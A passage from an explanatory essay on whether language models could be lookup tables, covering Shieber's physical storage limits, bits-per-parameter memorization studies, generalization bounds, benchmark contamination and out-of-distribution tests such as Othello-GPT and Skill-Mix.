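He puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims to have an almost exhaustive program that can pass the test without solving the hard problems of language and knowledge. This seems right. When he wrote in 2013, the available chatbots followed small scripts and were, in his words, "ridiculously easy to expose". A sceptic today might say that a language model is the hybrid Block had in mind. She would then have to show that most of the model's answers come from stored text and the rest only from tricks.

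### How long could a table last?

Shieber asks how long a lookup table could keep up a conversation if it used all the storage that physics allows.

Shieber begins with the Planck length, about 10^-35 metres. Storing anything in a smaller region would take so much energy that the region would collapse into a black hole. One bit per cubic Planck length is 10^105 bits per cubic metre. The part of the universe that could affect any given place has a volume of at most 10^79 cubic metres, so it could hold at most 10^184 bits. He rounds this up to 10^200 to be safe.

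Each extra bit of conversation doubles the number of entries the table needs. A store of 10^200 bits therefore runs out when the conversation reaches log₂(10^200) bits, or roughly 670. At one bit per character, that is about 670 characters, or 140 words, which people can say in less than a minute.

A stricter count would include only the judge's words, since the tree needs just one reply to each of her remarks. If the machine did half the talking, the conversation might last nearly a minute and a half, which is still far short of an hour.

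The result is not sensitive to the physics, because the length of the conversation depends on the logarithm of the storage. If Shieber's estimate of the storage were too low by a thousand orders of magnitude, the limit on conversation length would rise only to about 800 words. The estimate is more likely to be too high, because work on quantum gravity suggests that a region's surface area, rather than its volume, limits the information it can hold. That would cut the total to about 10^120 bits. The surface-area limit would hold however finely matter could be divided, so Shieber thinks that current physics rules out Block's head-sized library.

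In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber added that the machine has to fetch its reply before the test is over. Nothing travels faster than light, so in a test lasting *t* seconds the machine can use only entries stored within *t* light-seconds of the judge. If signals took no time, a table filling the observable universe could hold enough entries for a 36.6-second test. But a sphere with a radius of about 36.6 light-seconds holds only enough for 27.2 seconds, and a sphere with a radius of 27.2 light-seconds holds enough for 27.1. Repeating the calculation barely changes the result. This version of the argument does not depend on the size or age of the universe, because the machine cannot retrieve entries more than about 27 light-seconds away in time.

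Shieber's calculations cover several other cases, all at a speaking rate of 200 words a minute:

| Storage available to the table | Longest test it could pass |
|---|---|
| Observable universe, one bit per Planck volume, signals take no time | 36.6 seconds |
| Same density, allowing for the speed of light | 27.1 seconds |
| Sphere the size of the Earth, same density | 25.2 seconds |
| Limit based on surface area, allowing for the speed of light | about 18 seconds |
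| Sphere of one mile in radius, a terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

Only the last row has a storage density that an engineer might recognize, and it is still based on a ball of memory two miles across.

These limits apply to a table that covers every possible conversation. A machine that happened to store the replies to one particular judge's questions could pass her test with very little memory, so passing does not by itself show that a machine isn't a table. Shieber's 2007 article addresses this problem using interactive proofs, a method from computer science in which one party convinces another of a claim by answering randomly chosen questions. The chance of being fooled shrinks rapidly as the number of questions grows.

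Suppose the judge draws *k* sequences of remarks at random from all the possible ones, and passes the machine if it responds sensibly to at least three quarters of them. If the machine could handle fewer than half of all possible sequences, its chance of passing would be below e^(−*k*/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 sequences and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. A machine that passes can therefore almost certainly handle at least half of the possible sequences, and a table covering even half of them would be too large to exist.

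The weak point is the random sample, because real judges ask about the weather and where you grew up, and a fairly small table might cover much of what they are likely to say. Shieber recognizes that a judge can spoil the test by keeping to subjects the machine was prepared for. An outside observer would then see an impressive conversation that was not evidence of general ability. Ruling out a table requires questions so varied that nobody could have stored answers to most of them.

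Shieber concludes that the memorizing machine is not a valid objection to the Turing Test as a sufficient condition for intelligence. If a machine in our universe passed the test, that would be overwhelming evidence, though not logical proof, that it had not memorized its replies. He does not claim that passing would prove the machine intelligent, since there may be other objections to the test.

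### Should the definition rule out exponential growth?

Dennett's amendment, in Block's wording, requires an intelligent system to avert "exponential explosion of search". Block traces the idea to the artificial intelligence pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who said that the task of intelligence is to avert that explosion.

The amendment relies on the distinction between polynomial and exponential growth in computational complexity theory, which studies how the resources needed for a task grow with its size. Long multiplication of two *n*-digit numbers takes roughly *n*² steps, which is polynomial growth. Going from ten digits to twenty raises the count from about 100 steps to about 400. A multiplication table for *n*-digit numbers has about 10^(2*n*) entries, which is exponential growth, and the same change takes the table from about 10^20 entries to 10^40. Computer scientists usually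 expect methods with polynomial growth to remain practical as problems get bigger.

Strictly, Dennett's wording does not exclude Block's machine. Shieber points out that the combinatorial explosion is in the machine's storage, not its search, because following a branch of the tree takes only one step for each remark. He therefore rewords the condition to forbid storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.

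Block replies to Dennett with a dilemma about the word "avert". If it means avoiding exponential growth altogether, the amended definition may count humans as unintelligent, since our thinking may itself involve methods whose demands grow exponentially, and may succeed only because our problems are short enough. If "avert" means postponing the explosion for long enough to finish the task, a variant of the lookup machine might qualify too, since it might do so for long enough to pass a reasonable test.

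Shieber's figures seriously weaken the second half of this dilemma. A pure table can postpone the combinatorial explosion for less than half a minute of conversation, while people can talk for hours. A condition that required only postponing the explosion, with the resources of the actual universe, would therefore exclude the table and include us. Block could still appeal to his hybrid machine, but he would have to show that it could last an hour and that its tricks did not amount to intelligence.

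He also objects that the amendment is ad hoc because it rules out one counterexample but not others. Shieber answers that the amendment puts a natural requirement precisely, which is that the system must not have memorized its responses.

Besides the computer that tracks every particle in your body, Block's counterexamples include one that simulates your neurons and another that works from a complete theory of your psychology. None of the three need involve an exponential explosion. To suggest that the last one does not think, he replaces the computer with a tiny person who speaks only Chinese and has a manual describing your psychological mechanisms. When someone asks the robot to name its favourite philosopher, the person works out from the manual that you would make the sound "Heraclitus" and makes the robot produce it, without understanding the question or the answer.

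These cases are much closer to Searle's Chinese Room than to a lookup table, and Block was never very confident about them. According to Shieber, Block said in 2002 that his claim about the psychological simulation went too far. If the simulations are unintelligent, avoiding exponential growth is not enough for intelligence. Dennett's condition would still exclude the table, as he intended.

### A recent argument about consciousness

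The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has used a lookup table to argue that language models are not conscious. *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, by julianrdcosta, says that Hoel tests a theory of consciousness by comparing what it predicts from a system's internal workings with what observers would infer from the system's behaviour. Hoel then imagines replacing a language model with a table that gives the same outputs.

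If a theory of consciousness relies on a system's internal workings, its prediction changes when a lookup table replaces the language model, but the behaviour stays the same. For at least one of the two systems, the prediction then disagrees with what we infer from behaviour, which falsifies the theory. If the theory relies only on behaviour, the prediction and the inference can never disagree, so nothing could test it. Hoel concludes that a language model could not be conscious under any testable, non-trivial theory.

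julianrdcosta replies that nobody could build the table. For Pythia-12b, a fairly small model that takes up about 40 gigabytes, a table of outputs for every possible input would need 1.8 × 10^9641 bytes. A machine that cannot exist produces no behaviour for anyone to observe, so on this view the comparison that is supposed to falsify the theory never takes place.

A commenter under the post, evidently Hoel, replies that a substitute does not have to be physically possible to build. He argues that if we could define a machine that would refute general relativity, the theory would fail even if the machine were too big to build. He adds that the lookup table is only the simplest of several substitutes, some of them ordinary neural networks, and that his argument uses a chain of them.

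Hoel has the stronger argument in this exchange, because a theory of which internal workings produce consciousness has consequences for imaginary systems as well as real ones. For the same reason, Block did not need to build his machine. But the size of the table does count against Hoel's claim, quoted in the post, that such substitutions are "actually constructible" for language models.

A more serious problem is that the argument assumes we should draw the same inference when the table replaces the model. People who discovered that a system was reading out stored replies would probably stop taking its conversation as a sign of consciousness, just as they stop admiring a chess player once they learn that he is copying grandmasters.

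## What does comparing storage with possible prompts prove about a language model?

A table of every hour-long conversation would not fit in the observable universe. A language model has vastly less storage, so even a table for a much smaller set of prompts would not fit in it. How small the set can be depends on how much information the model's parameters hold, which several research groups have measured.

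### How much a parameter holds

A parameter stored as a 16-bit number can hold at most 16 bits of information, and training fills only part of that space. *How much do language models memorize?* measured how much by training models on text with no pattern in it. Each token was drawn at random from a set of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits of information (2^11 is 2,048), and each sequence of 64 tokens carried 704 bits. Because knowing one sequence didn't help predict another, a model could beat chance on a sequence only by storing something about it.

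To count the stored bits, the researchers used the link between prediction and compression. If a model gives a token probability *p*, a program that uses the model to encode text needs −log₂ *p* bits for that token. With uniform guessing, the program needs 704 bits per sequence. If it needs only 100 bits for a sequence when using a trained model, the model must store the other 604.

The models used the GPT-2 design and had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. They stored small sets of sequences completely, but as the sets grew, the amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, the content of some 36,000 sequences. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These figures are lower bounds, since a better training method might store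 more.

The researchers then switched to deduplicated web text. A model that knows English can predict a web page quite well without having stored it, so they counted as stored only the bits by which a model beat a reference model trained on far more text. While the training set was small, the models stored individual passages. As the set approached the models' capacity, their predictions on new text got worse, but once it exceeded that capacity, the predictions improved rapidly. One explanation the researchers offer is that a model with no room left for separate passages has to save space by sharing information between them.

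They also tested whether the models could complete a passage exactly from its first 32 tokens. Models with very small training sets completed every passage they had trained on. Models with the largest sets completed training passages about as often as passages they had never seen, so their remaining successes came from text that was easy to predict. Reproducing a short passage word for word is therefore weaker evidence of storage than it seems.

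Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured stored facts instead of stored strings. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each random attributes such as a birth date, university and employer, and trained models on their biographies. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. At 2 bits, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. But when seven eighths of the training text was junk, capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. A model trained on the web may therefore hold much less than these figures suggest.

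Most later measurements fall in the same range, which *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives as 2 to 4 bits per parameter. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) repeated the random-token experiment on a model with 2.2 million parameters. The model stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 training steps and 3.95 after 256,000, so a short experiment can understate capacity. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured only 0.785 bits per parameter in small models that learned one random label per example.

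One recent result seems to contradict these figures. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) report that the number of facts a model can memorize grows exponentially with its width (the length of the vector it uses for each token). A width of about 3 was enough to memorize 45 random facts, and a width of 19 was enough for 49,920. If capacity grew exponentially with the number of parameters, the storage comparison might no longer show that a model is too small to hold a lookup table.

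Basareh and colleagues' models had to store the facts and also a vector for every person, place or thing mentioned in them. At the largest size there were 16,640 of these vectors, and they made up 99 per cent of the parameters. Each fact picked out one of the 16,640 people, places or things and so carried about 14 bits, which makes 700,000 bits in all. The whole model had about 321,000 parameters, which works out to about 2.2 bits per parameter. Over the six largest sets of facts, the figure was between 2.04 and 2.19, with signs of levelling off.

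### A trillion parameters against 10^15 prompts

A model with a trillion (10^12) parameters that stores 4 bits in each, at the top of the usual range, holds 4 × 10^12 bits. A 200-word answer takes about 1,000 bits at Shannon's rate of five bits per word, so the model has room for about 4 billion such answers if it stores nothing else.

Suppose people might type any of 10^15 prompts, which was Block's guess at the number of sensible twenty-word sentences. Separate answers to all of them would take 10^18 bits, or 250,000 times what the model holds. The answers still wouldn't fit if the assumptions were much more favorable. If training somehow filled all 16 bits of every parameter, the answers would need 62,500 times the available space. If instead every prompt were a yes-or-no question with a one-bit answer, they would need 250 times what the model holds.

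Current systems can also search the web while they answer, so they aren't limited to what their parameters store. The training data for Meta's Llama 3 models gives a rough idea of how much text they could search. *How much do language models memorize?* uses the example of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. That is enough text for 60 billion 200-word answers, at about 250 tokens each. Adding the 4 billion answers in the parameters brings the total to 64 billion, and the possible prompts still outnumber the answers by nearly 16,000 to one.

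For single-sentence prompts, search has considerably narrowed the gap between storage and possible prompts, and more disks could close it. The 10^18 bits required, or 125 petabytes, would fit on about 6,000 hard disks of 20 terabytes each, which a large company could easily buy. But nobody has written the answers, and each of the world's eight billion people would have to write 125,000 of them. The lack of written answers therefore limits a lookup table before storage does. For longer prompts, storage is hopeless again, since ordinary English has about 10^150 strings of 100 words.

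### Counting functions instead of answers

So far each answer has taken up its own space. Someone might object that a clever enough code could squeeze the answers together, especially as neural networks do not keep their memories in separate places. A more general argument covers every possible code:

1. A store of *C* bits can be in at most 2^*C* different states.
2. If the software always picks the most probable token, each state fixes one function from prompts to answers. The store can therefore specify at most 2^*C* functions.
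3. If there are *N* prompts and *A* possible answers to each, there are *A*^*N* ways of assigning answers to prompts.
4. A machine that could be set up to produce any of these assignments therefore needs 2^*C* to be at least *A*^*N*, which means that *C* must be at least *N* log₂ *A*.

Three yes-or-no questions, for example, have eight possible answer sheets. Two bits have only four states, so no code can represent more than four of the sheets. With 10^15 prompts and 1,000-bit answers, *N* log₂ *A* is 10^18 bits, as before.

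A machine that only has to get 90 per cent of *N* yes-or-no questions right still needs about 0.53*N* bits. Each of its states produces one answer sheet, which is accurate enough for about 2^(0.47*N*) of the 2^*N* possible correct sheets, those that differ from it in at most a tenth of the places. For 10^15 questions, the machine needs more than 130 times as many bits as the trillion-parameter model holds.

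The storage requirement falls further because open questions have many good answers. If one in every 2^100 possible replies to a prompt is good enough, the machine needs only about 100 bits per prompt, however long the replies are. The total for 10^15 prompts is then 10^17 bits, which is still 25,000 times too much. But if "That's interesting, tell me more" counts as a good reply to every prompt, the machine needs almost no storage. The argument therefore requires a standard for good answers that a stock reply would not meet.

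The formula gives the storage needed for an *arbitrary* assignment of answers, such as one chosen by tossing coins. A trillion-parameter model could still answer 10^15 prompts well, because the answers people want are not arbitrary. The rules of long multiplication, for example, determine every product. If a model correctly answers far more prompts than it could store separate answers to, the answers must have regularities like this, and the model must be using some of them.

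This also applies to search. The web supplies possible answers, but a search system still has to match passages to prompts. If a passage can start at any of 15 trillion tokens, specifying one takes about 44 bits, so an arbitrary pairing of 10^15 prompts with passages would take 4.4 × 10^16 bits, or 11,000 times what the model holds. Real search systems don't have to store such a pairing because a passage that answers a question usually shares words or subject matter with it, and they can use that regularity to find the passage.

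### How much of a regularity is enough?

The proof does not show which regularities a model uses, and some regularities are very simple. *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning* (Resnick, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of five shapes in five colours. Listing every combination takes 25 entries, but separate lists of shapes and colours take only ten in total and can still describe a red circle. With six lists of ten symbols each, 60 entries cover a million combinations. Each list is still a lookup table, though, and whether several small tables together amount to something better is a separate question.

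*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* sets a higher standard, under which a system knows a domain only if its description stays the same length while the number of inputs it can handle grows without limit. An electronic circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers fails this test, because adding longer numbers takes a bigger circuit. Yet a few hundred components are enough to add all 2^128 pairs of 64-bit numbers, too many for any table to store. The counting argument shows that a successful model is more compact than a table of separate answers, but not that it has anything as general as the rules of arithmetic.

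A regularity in the answers also helps only if the model learns it during training. Basareh and colleagues tested this with facts that came in pairs, so that if Ann was Bob's sibling then Bob was Ann's. With 360 or more facts, a model needed less width for these than for random facts, provided the researchers tuned its training thoroughly. When they tuned only two settings, the models needed the same width for both kinds, as if they had not learned the pattern.

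A model may generalize even if it has enough room to store its training examples. Song and Ye found this with small models that learned modular division, in which numbers wrap around at a prime, as hours do on a clock. They trained each model on half of the possible problems and tested it on the rest. For the prime 113, the training half had 6,328 problems, whose answers would take about 43,000 bits to store. By their measure of capacity, a model with 55,000 parameters could have memorized all of them.

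Some models with more capacity than they needed still solved unseen problems as soon as they had learned the training ones. Only larger models consistently memorized first and generalized later, a pattern called grokking. Song and Ye explain this by the relative speed of learning and memorizing. They measured how long models of each size took to learn the division problems and to memorize the same amount of random data. In the smaller models, memorizing was slower, so training reached the general solution first. The size at which memorizing became faster roughly predicted the size at which consistent grokking began, though with a systematic error.

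Resnick and colleagues expected networks above a certain size to memorize combinations of symbols instead of learning the separate lists, but they found no such upper limit. Showing that a model has enough storage to hold a lookup table therefore doesn't prove that the model is one.

### Does the model answer most of the prompts?

A trillion-parameter model that answered only 4 billion of the 10^15 prompts well would be consistent with every formula above, and it could be a lookup table. The counting argument assumes that the model answers far more prompts well, which arithmetic cannot establish. This assumption was false in one case in the random-token experiments, where the model failed on most of a training set that held far more than it could store and had no regularities to exploit.

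In principle, the premise is easy to test. A table with separate entries for 4 billion of the 10^15 prompts would cover one in 250,000. If an examiner drew 100 prompts at random, the chance that the table contained any of them would be only about one in 2,500. A model that answered 60 of the 100 well could not have done so by using a table of this size, unless stock replies or lucky guesses were enough to pass.

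But the prompts have to be drawn at random, and nobody has a list of 10^15 sensible prompts to draw from. Examiners tend to think up common questions, which a much smaller table might cover. Prompts written to be unlike anything in the training text are a better test.

### Comparing storage with the training text

A second comparison, between storage and training text, avoids guessing how many prompts are possible. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters would hold about 29 billion bits. It was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.002 bits for each token. At Shannon's rate, English carries about four bits per token, so the model has room for roughly one in every 2,000 tokens it trained on. It can store frequently repeated passages, but not most of the text.

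The premise is much easier to check here because the developer can measure how well the model predicts its own training text. A model that predicts most of that text well must be exploiting regularities in the text. By a theorem from statistics, such a model will do nearly as well on new text of the same kind.

The theorem is often called the Occam bound, after the principle that simpler explanations are better. It concerns a model's *loss*, a measure of its errors, which here has to lie between 0 and 1. The loss might be the proportion of next tokens that the model gets wrong. Suppose the model takes *C* bits to write down and trains on *m* independent examples. With probability at least 1 − *δ*,

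expected loss ≤ training loss + √((*C* ln 2 + ln(1/*δ*)) / 2*m*).

*The No Free Lunch Theorem* (2023) gives a version in which the length of the shortest program that produces the model takes the place of *C*. The proof of the simple version is short:

1. Take one model, chosen before anyone sees the data. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its loss on *m* random examples is more than *ε* below its expected loss is at most e^(−2*mε*²).
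2. Training chooses the model after seeing the data, and might choose one that happened to be lucky. But *C* bits can describe at most 2^*C* models, so the probability that *any* of them is that lucky is at most 2^*C* × e^(−2*mε*²).
3. Setting this equal to *δ* and solving for *ε* gives the square root in the formula.

A model that memorized its examples would have a low training loss and a high expected loss. The bound rules this out when *C* is small compared with *m*. For 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each, *C* is 1.28 × 10^11. If the 15 trillion tokens were all independent examples, the square root would be about 0.05, so a model that got 40 per cent of next tokens wrong in training would get at most about 45 per cent wrong on new text.

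The *C* in the formula is the size of the file that describes the model. The lower figure of 3.6 bits per parameter cannot replace it, because that figure measures how much random text the parameters can store. Using a smaller *C* requires compressing the model and measuring the loss of the compressed version. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) uses this kind of bound to explain how very flexible models can generalize. Even if training could have produced any program, the result will generalize if it fits the data well and compresses well.

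### Tokens are not independent examples

However, the 0.05 figure is not a valid guarantee, because the tokens in a document depend on one another. After "Barack", the next token is very likely "Obama", and an article that mentions penguins once will probably mention them again. A thousand copies of an article provide no more evidence about language than one copy, even though they contain a thousand times as many tokens.

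The obvious remedy, treating whole documents as the independent examples, would make the bound vacuous, meaning that it guarantees nothing. If the average document had 1,500 tokens, the 15 trillion tokens would make only 10 billion documents. The square root would then be about 2.1, but the loss cannot exceed 1.

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, found a way to count individual tokens as data points. At each point in the text, they compare the loss on the token that actually came next with the average loss over all the tokens that might have come next, given the earlier text. The difference is zero on average, whatever the earlier text was. The running total of these differences is therefore a martingale, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game where her stakes may depend on earlier rounds. Azuma's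 inequality limits how far this total is likely to drift from zero. The resulting bound has the same form as the Occam bound, with the number of tokens as *m*.

The main measure of loss was the number of bits needed to encode each token, which can grow without limit as the probability a model gives the right token approaches zero. Mixing a small amount of uniform guessing into the predictions kept the loss finite. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, compressed to about 2 bits per parameter, the bound was 6.39 bits per token on a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens. Uniform guessing would take 14.97 bits. The 7-billion-parameter version had a better bound of 4.28 bits because its smaller file more than offset its poorer predictions.

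They also calculated bounds for actual lookup tables, in this case Markov chains, which record how often each token followed each sequence of one, two or more previous tokens. They compared these with versions of GPT-2 that could see the same number of previous tokens. The bounds are guaranteed upper limits on the loss, so lower is better, and uniform guessing has a loss of 15.6 bits.

| Previous tokens visible | Bound for the table (bits per token) | Bound for GPT-2 (bits per token) |
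|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.3 | 13.9 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 11.1 |
| 2 | 15.3 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 22.4 | 7.9 |
| 1,024 | not calculated | 7.6 |

The table needs more entries as the context gets longer, so its *C* grows until the guarantee is useless. GPT-2 can use the extra context without growing in the same way. This is probably the most direct evidence in these studies that a language model does something a table of its training text could not do in the same space.

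But the table that looks at one previous token has a good generalization guarantee, and it beats GPT-2 when GPT-2 is also limited to one previous token. A small table can generalize in the statistical sense because common pairs of tokens in old text are also common in new text. The bound therefore excludes tables that are too big for their training text, but it would not exclude a compact table of frequent phrases that predicted well enough.

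Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the token-level bound by accounting for how much the loss varies between tokens. If it varies little, the bound on the gap between training loss and expected loss shrinks roughly in proportion to *C*/*m* instead of its square root, which makes it much tighter when *C*/*m* is small. They tested the bound on Pythia, a family of models whose training text is public, after each model had trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. In a typical case, the gap is at most 1.8 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), while the training loss is around 2 nats and uniform guessing gives a loss of about 11.

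They also estimated how much information a model takes in from its training text. To do this, they added up how much worse the model predicted each new passage the first time than the finished model would. For the Pythia models, this total grew roughly as the square root of model size. On that trend, a model 100 times bigger, trained on 100 times as much text, would take in only about ten times as much information. A table that added an entry for each new passage would take in about 100 times as much.

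This is evidence against wholesale storage, but it is not very strong yet. For all the Pythia models, counting parameters gives a smaller upper limit on their information than this method does. Finzi and colleagues expect the method to give the smaller limit only for models with more than about 20 or 30 billion parameters.

### Guarantees only for similar text

The Occam bound compares training examples with new examples from the same source. For a model trained on English web pages, it gives a guarantee about other English web pages but none about chemistry problems in Finnish. The token-level bound from Lotfi and colleagues is narrower. It averages over the contexts that occurred in the text they measured, and estimates how well the model would do if each next token were drawn again. Many contexts, especially at the start of a sentence, allow a wide range of continuations, so a model could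 not do well by remembering which one it saw. But the bound does not cover contexts that never occurred, which include most of the prompts in the counting argument.

People's questions to a chatbot also differ from a random sample of web text. Lotfi and colleagues calculated worse bounds for Meta's chat versions of Llama 2 than for the originals, because training for conversation had made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, though not necessarily at answering questions. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their bound concerns single tokens, and that the quality of whole passages a model writes may matter more.

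Finally, the bounds concern average loss. Sums of two twenty-digit numbers make up a tiny part of the web, so a model could get every one of them wrong without noticeably raising that average.

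## Do language models answer prompts whose answers could not have been stored?

The counting argument concerns all the prompts that people might type, but people actually type only a tiny fraction of them, and some far more often than others. A table that answered only the popular questions, which come up millions of times, could satisfy most users while covering almost none of the possible prompts.

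### How far would a table of common prompts go?

Suppose there are 10^15 possible prompts, and each one's frequency is proportional to 1 divided by its rank. The second most common prompt then comes up half as often as the most common, and the third comes up a third as often. Words in English text roughly follow this pattern, known as Zipf's law. The *n* most common prompts make up this share of all requests:

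(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10^15)

Each sum is close to the natural logarithm of its last denominator, plus 0.58. The trillion-parameter model in the storage comparison could store about 4 billion answers. With *n* at 4 billion, the top sum is about 22.7 and the bottom sum is about 35.1. The table would therefore answer about 65 per cent of requests while storing answers to only one in 250,000 possible prompts.

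The result depends heavily on how steeply frequency falls with rank. The same table covers 27 per cent of requests if frequency is proportional to 1/rank^0.9, and 92 per cent if it is proportional to 1/rank^1.1.

Real prompts need not follow any of these curves. Google has said for many years that about 15 per cent of the searches it receives each day are new to it, so most are repeats. But searches are usually a few words long, and a prompt to a chatbot may include the user's own essay or code, so exact repeats are probably less common among prompts. Published chat logs are too small to show how far down the list a table would have to go. Two well-known logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, contain about a million conversations each, and on the 1/rank curve the 4-billionth prompt would come up about once in 140 billion requests.

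The illustration assumes that the table's maker knows which 4 billion prompts are the most common and has good answers to all of them, which favours the table. Even so, a model that answered 65 out of 100 typical requests well might be such a table. A score of 95 would be harder to explain this way, but a sceptic could reply that the most common prompts make up a larger share of real requests than the illustration assumes. Testing the model on rare and new prompts avoids this objection, because an exact lookup table has no entries for them.

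### Test questions in the training text

Many of the standard tests for language models are on the web, where companies collect their training text. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, sampled 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and searched the web for each one. They flagged a question if the search results contained both the exact text of the correct answer and more than 30 per cent of the question's eight-word sequences. They flagged 13.8 per cent of the questions, including six of the nine on philosophy. Each search returned only five snippets, so the true proportion on the web may be higher.

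A question can be on the web without being in a model's memory, so they also tested six models from 2024 and 2025. They hid one of the wrong options, told the model which option was right, and asked for the hidden text. On average, the models reproduced it word for word 14.2 per cent of the time. Knowing the subject doesn't tell you how an examiner worded a wrong answer, so an exact match is a reasonable sign that the model has stored the question. Some wrong options are easy to guess, though, such as the missing number in a regular series.

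Reddy M and Karmakar's headline figure, that 72.5 per cent of the questions triggered signs of memorization, is much weaker evidence because it also counts cases where a model recovered only half of a hidden option or filled in one missing word of a question. They compare filling in the word with picking one at random from the whole vocabulary, but a missing word is often obvious from the rest of the sentence. They calculated, rather than measured, their estimate that contamination raised scores by about 4 percentage points, multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4.

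The ARC-AGI tests provide evidence of contamination in a newer model, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The first two versions of these tests are puzzles made of coloured grids, with each colour represented by a digit. The test-taker sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that Gemini's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which correctly match the digits to their colours, although the prompt contained neither the colour code nor the name of the test. The model had evidently trained on material about ARC puzzles, but this does not show that it had seen the private puzzles used for scoring.

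To avoid contamination, researchers need prompts whose answers they have good reason to think were missing from the training text.

### Othello with an opening removed

Researchers can check whether a model could have stored an answer by training it on data they control. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) did this in *Emergent World Representations* with a small model now known as Othello-GPT, which reads and writes Othello moves instead of words. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

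The researchers trained the model on 20 million randomly generated games. Its input was only a list of squares in the order of play, with no picture of the board or statement of the rules. The move it rated most probable was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time.

The first player has four possible opening moves. To test for memorization, the researchers generated a new training set that excluded one of these openings, which removed a quarter of the game tree. A model trained on this set still chose illegal moves only 0.02 per cent of the time in games it had never seen. An exact lookup table made from the training games would have had no entry for a game with the missing opening.

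Even with all four openings included, most test games would soon reach a sequence of moves the model had not seen. There are about 212 million legal ways to play the first eleven moves, and 20 million games can contain at most 20 million of them.

The experiment tested whether moves were legal, not whether they were good. Also, different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so some positions in the missing games may have appeared in other games in the training set. But looking up those positions in a table indexed by board position would first require computing the board from the list of moves, which is a large part of the task.

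Li and colleagues could also read the state of the board from the numbers inside the model. When they changed those numbers to correspond to a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to suit that board. Yetman recommends this kind of intervention to test whether a system uses an internal state as a stand-in for something else.

Researchers have since disagreed about what the model learned. According to *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 LessWrong post, the model tracks the board with many separate rules that each concern a few squares. Such a rule might apply when someone has just played on a particular square and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. The model seems to have learned different versions of the capture rule for different places on the board, whereas a person who knows how to capture discs can apply one rule anywhere.

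Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether Othello models treat two lists of moves alike when both lead to the same board. A model trained on championship games often failed this test, even though nearly all its moves were legal. A model trained on random games did much better, perhaps because random play leads to a wider range of positions.

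These findings are evidence against the idea that Othello-GPT learned the rules as a person would state them. They do not support the claim that it relies on exact lookup, because a rule about a few squares still applies in games that nobody has stored.

### Rotated colours and combined skills

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, found a way to test a model without controlling its training text. A computer can describe a colour by three numbers, for the amounts of red, green and blue. Patel and Pavlick gave language models examples of these codes with their names, then asked them to name other codes. The web has many lists that pair colour codes with names, so a correct answer might have come from storage.

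They therefore also rotated the colours, so that each name went with a different colour's code but the relations between colours stayed the same. A stored list would now give wrong answers, but a system that knew how colours relate could work out the new names from the examples. GPT-3, the largest model they tested, did about as well on the rotated colours as on the real ones. It did much worse when they assigned names at random, which left no pattern to find. Smaller models struggled throughout.

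GPT-3 was far from accurate even with the real colours, and the examples in the prompt helped it somewhat. If a test colour was close to an example, GPT-3 might have answered correctly just by repeating that example's name. But the prompt supplied the names in the rotated examples, so GPT-3 could not have taken them from a list memorized in training.

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) gives a model a random topic and several random language skills, and asks for a few sentences on the topic that use all the skills. The test draws from 100 topics and 101 skills, such as metaphor, spatial reasoning and self-serving bias. There are about 79 million ways to choose five skills from 101, so with 100 topics there are about 7.9 billion possible prompts.

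A trillion-parameter model could store a text for each of the 7.9 billion prompts. A 60-word text takes about 300 bits, so all of them would take 2.4 × 10^12 bits. The researchers argue that the training text probably did not contain most of the combinations.

Its strength depends on how common the skills are. Suppose the training text has 15 trillion tokens, or 300 billion passages of 50 tokens. If each skill appears in 1 per cent of passages, the topic appears in one passage in 10,000, and all of these occur independently, the expected number of passages with a given combination is

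300 billion × 0.01^5 × 0.0001 = 0.003.

If each skill appears in 5 per cent of passages, the expected number of suitable passages is about nine. So the argument that the answers could not have been stored is convincing for unusual skills but weak for common ones. Exact lookup has another problem in both cases. Writers seldom label the metaphors or self-serving biases they use, so a stored passage might be a good answer to a Skill-Mix prompt, but its text would not match the words of the prompt.

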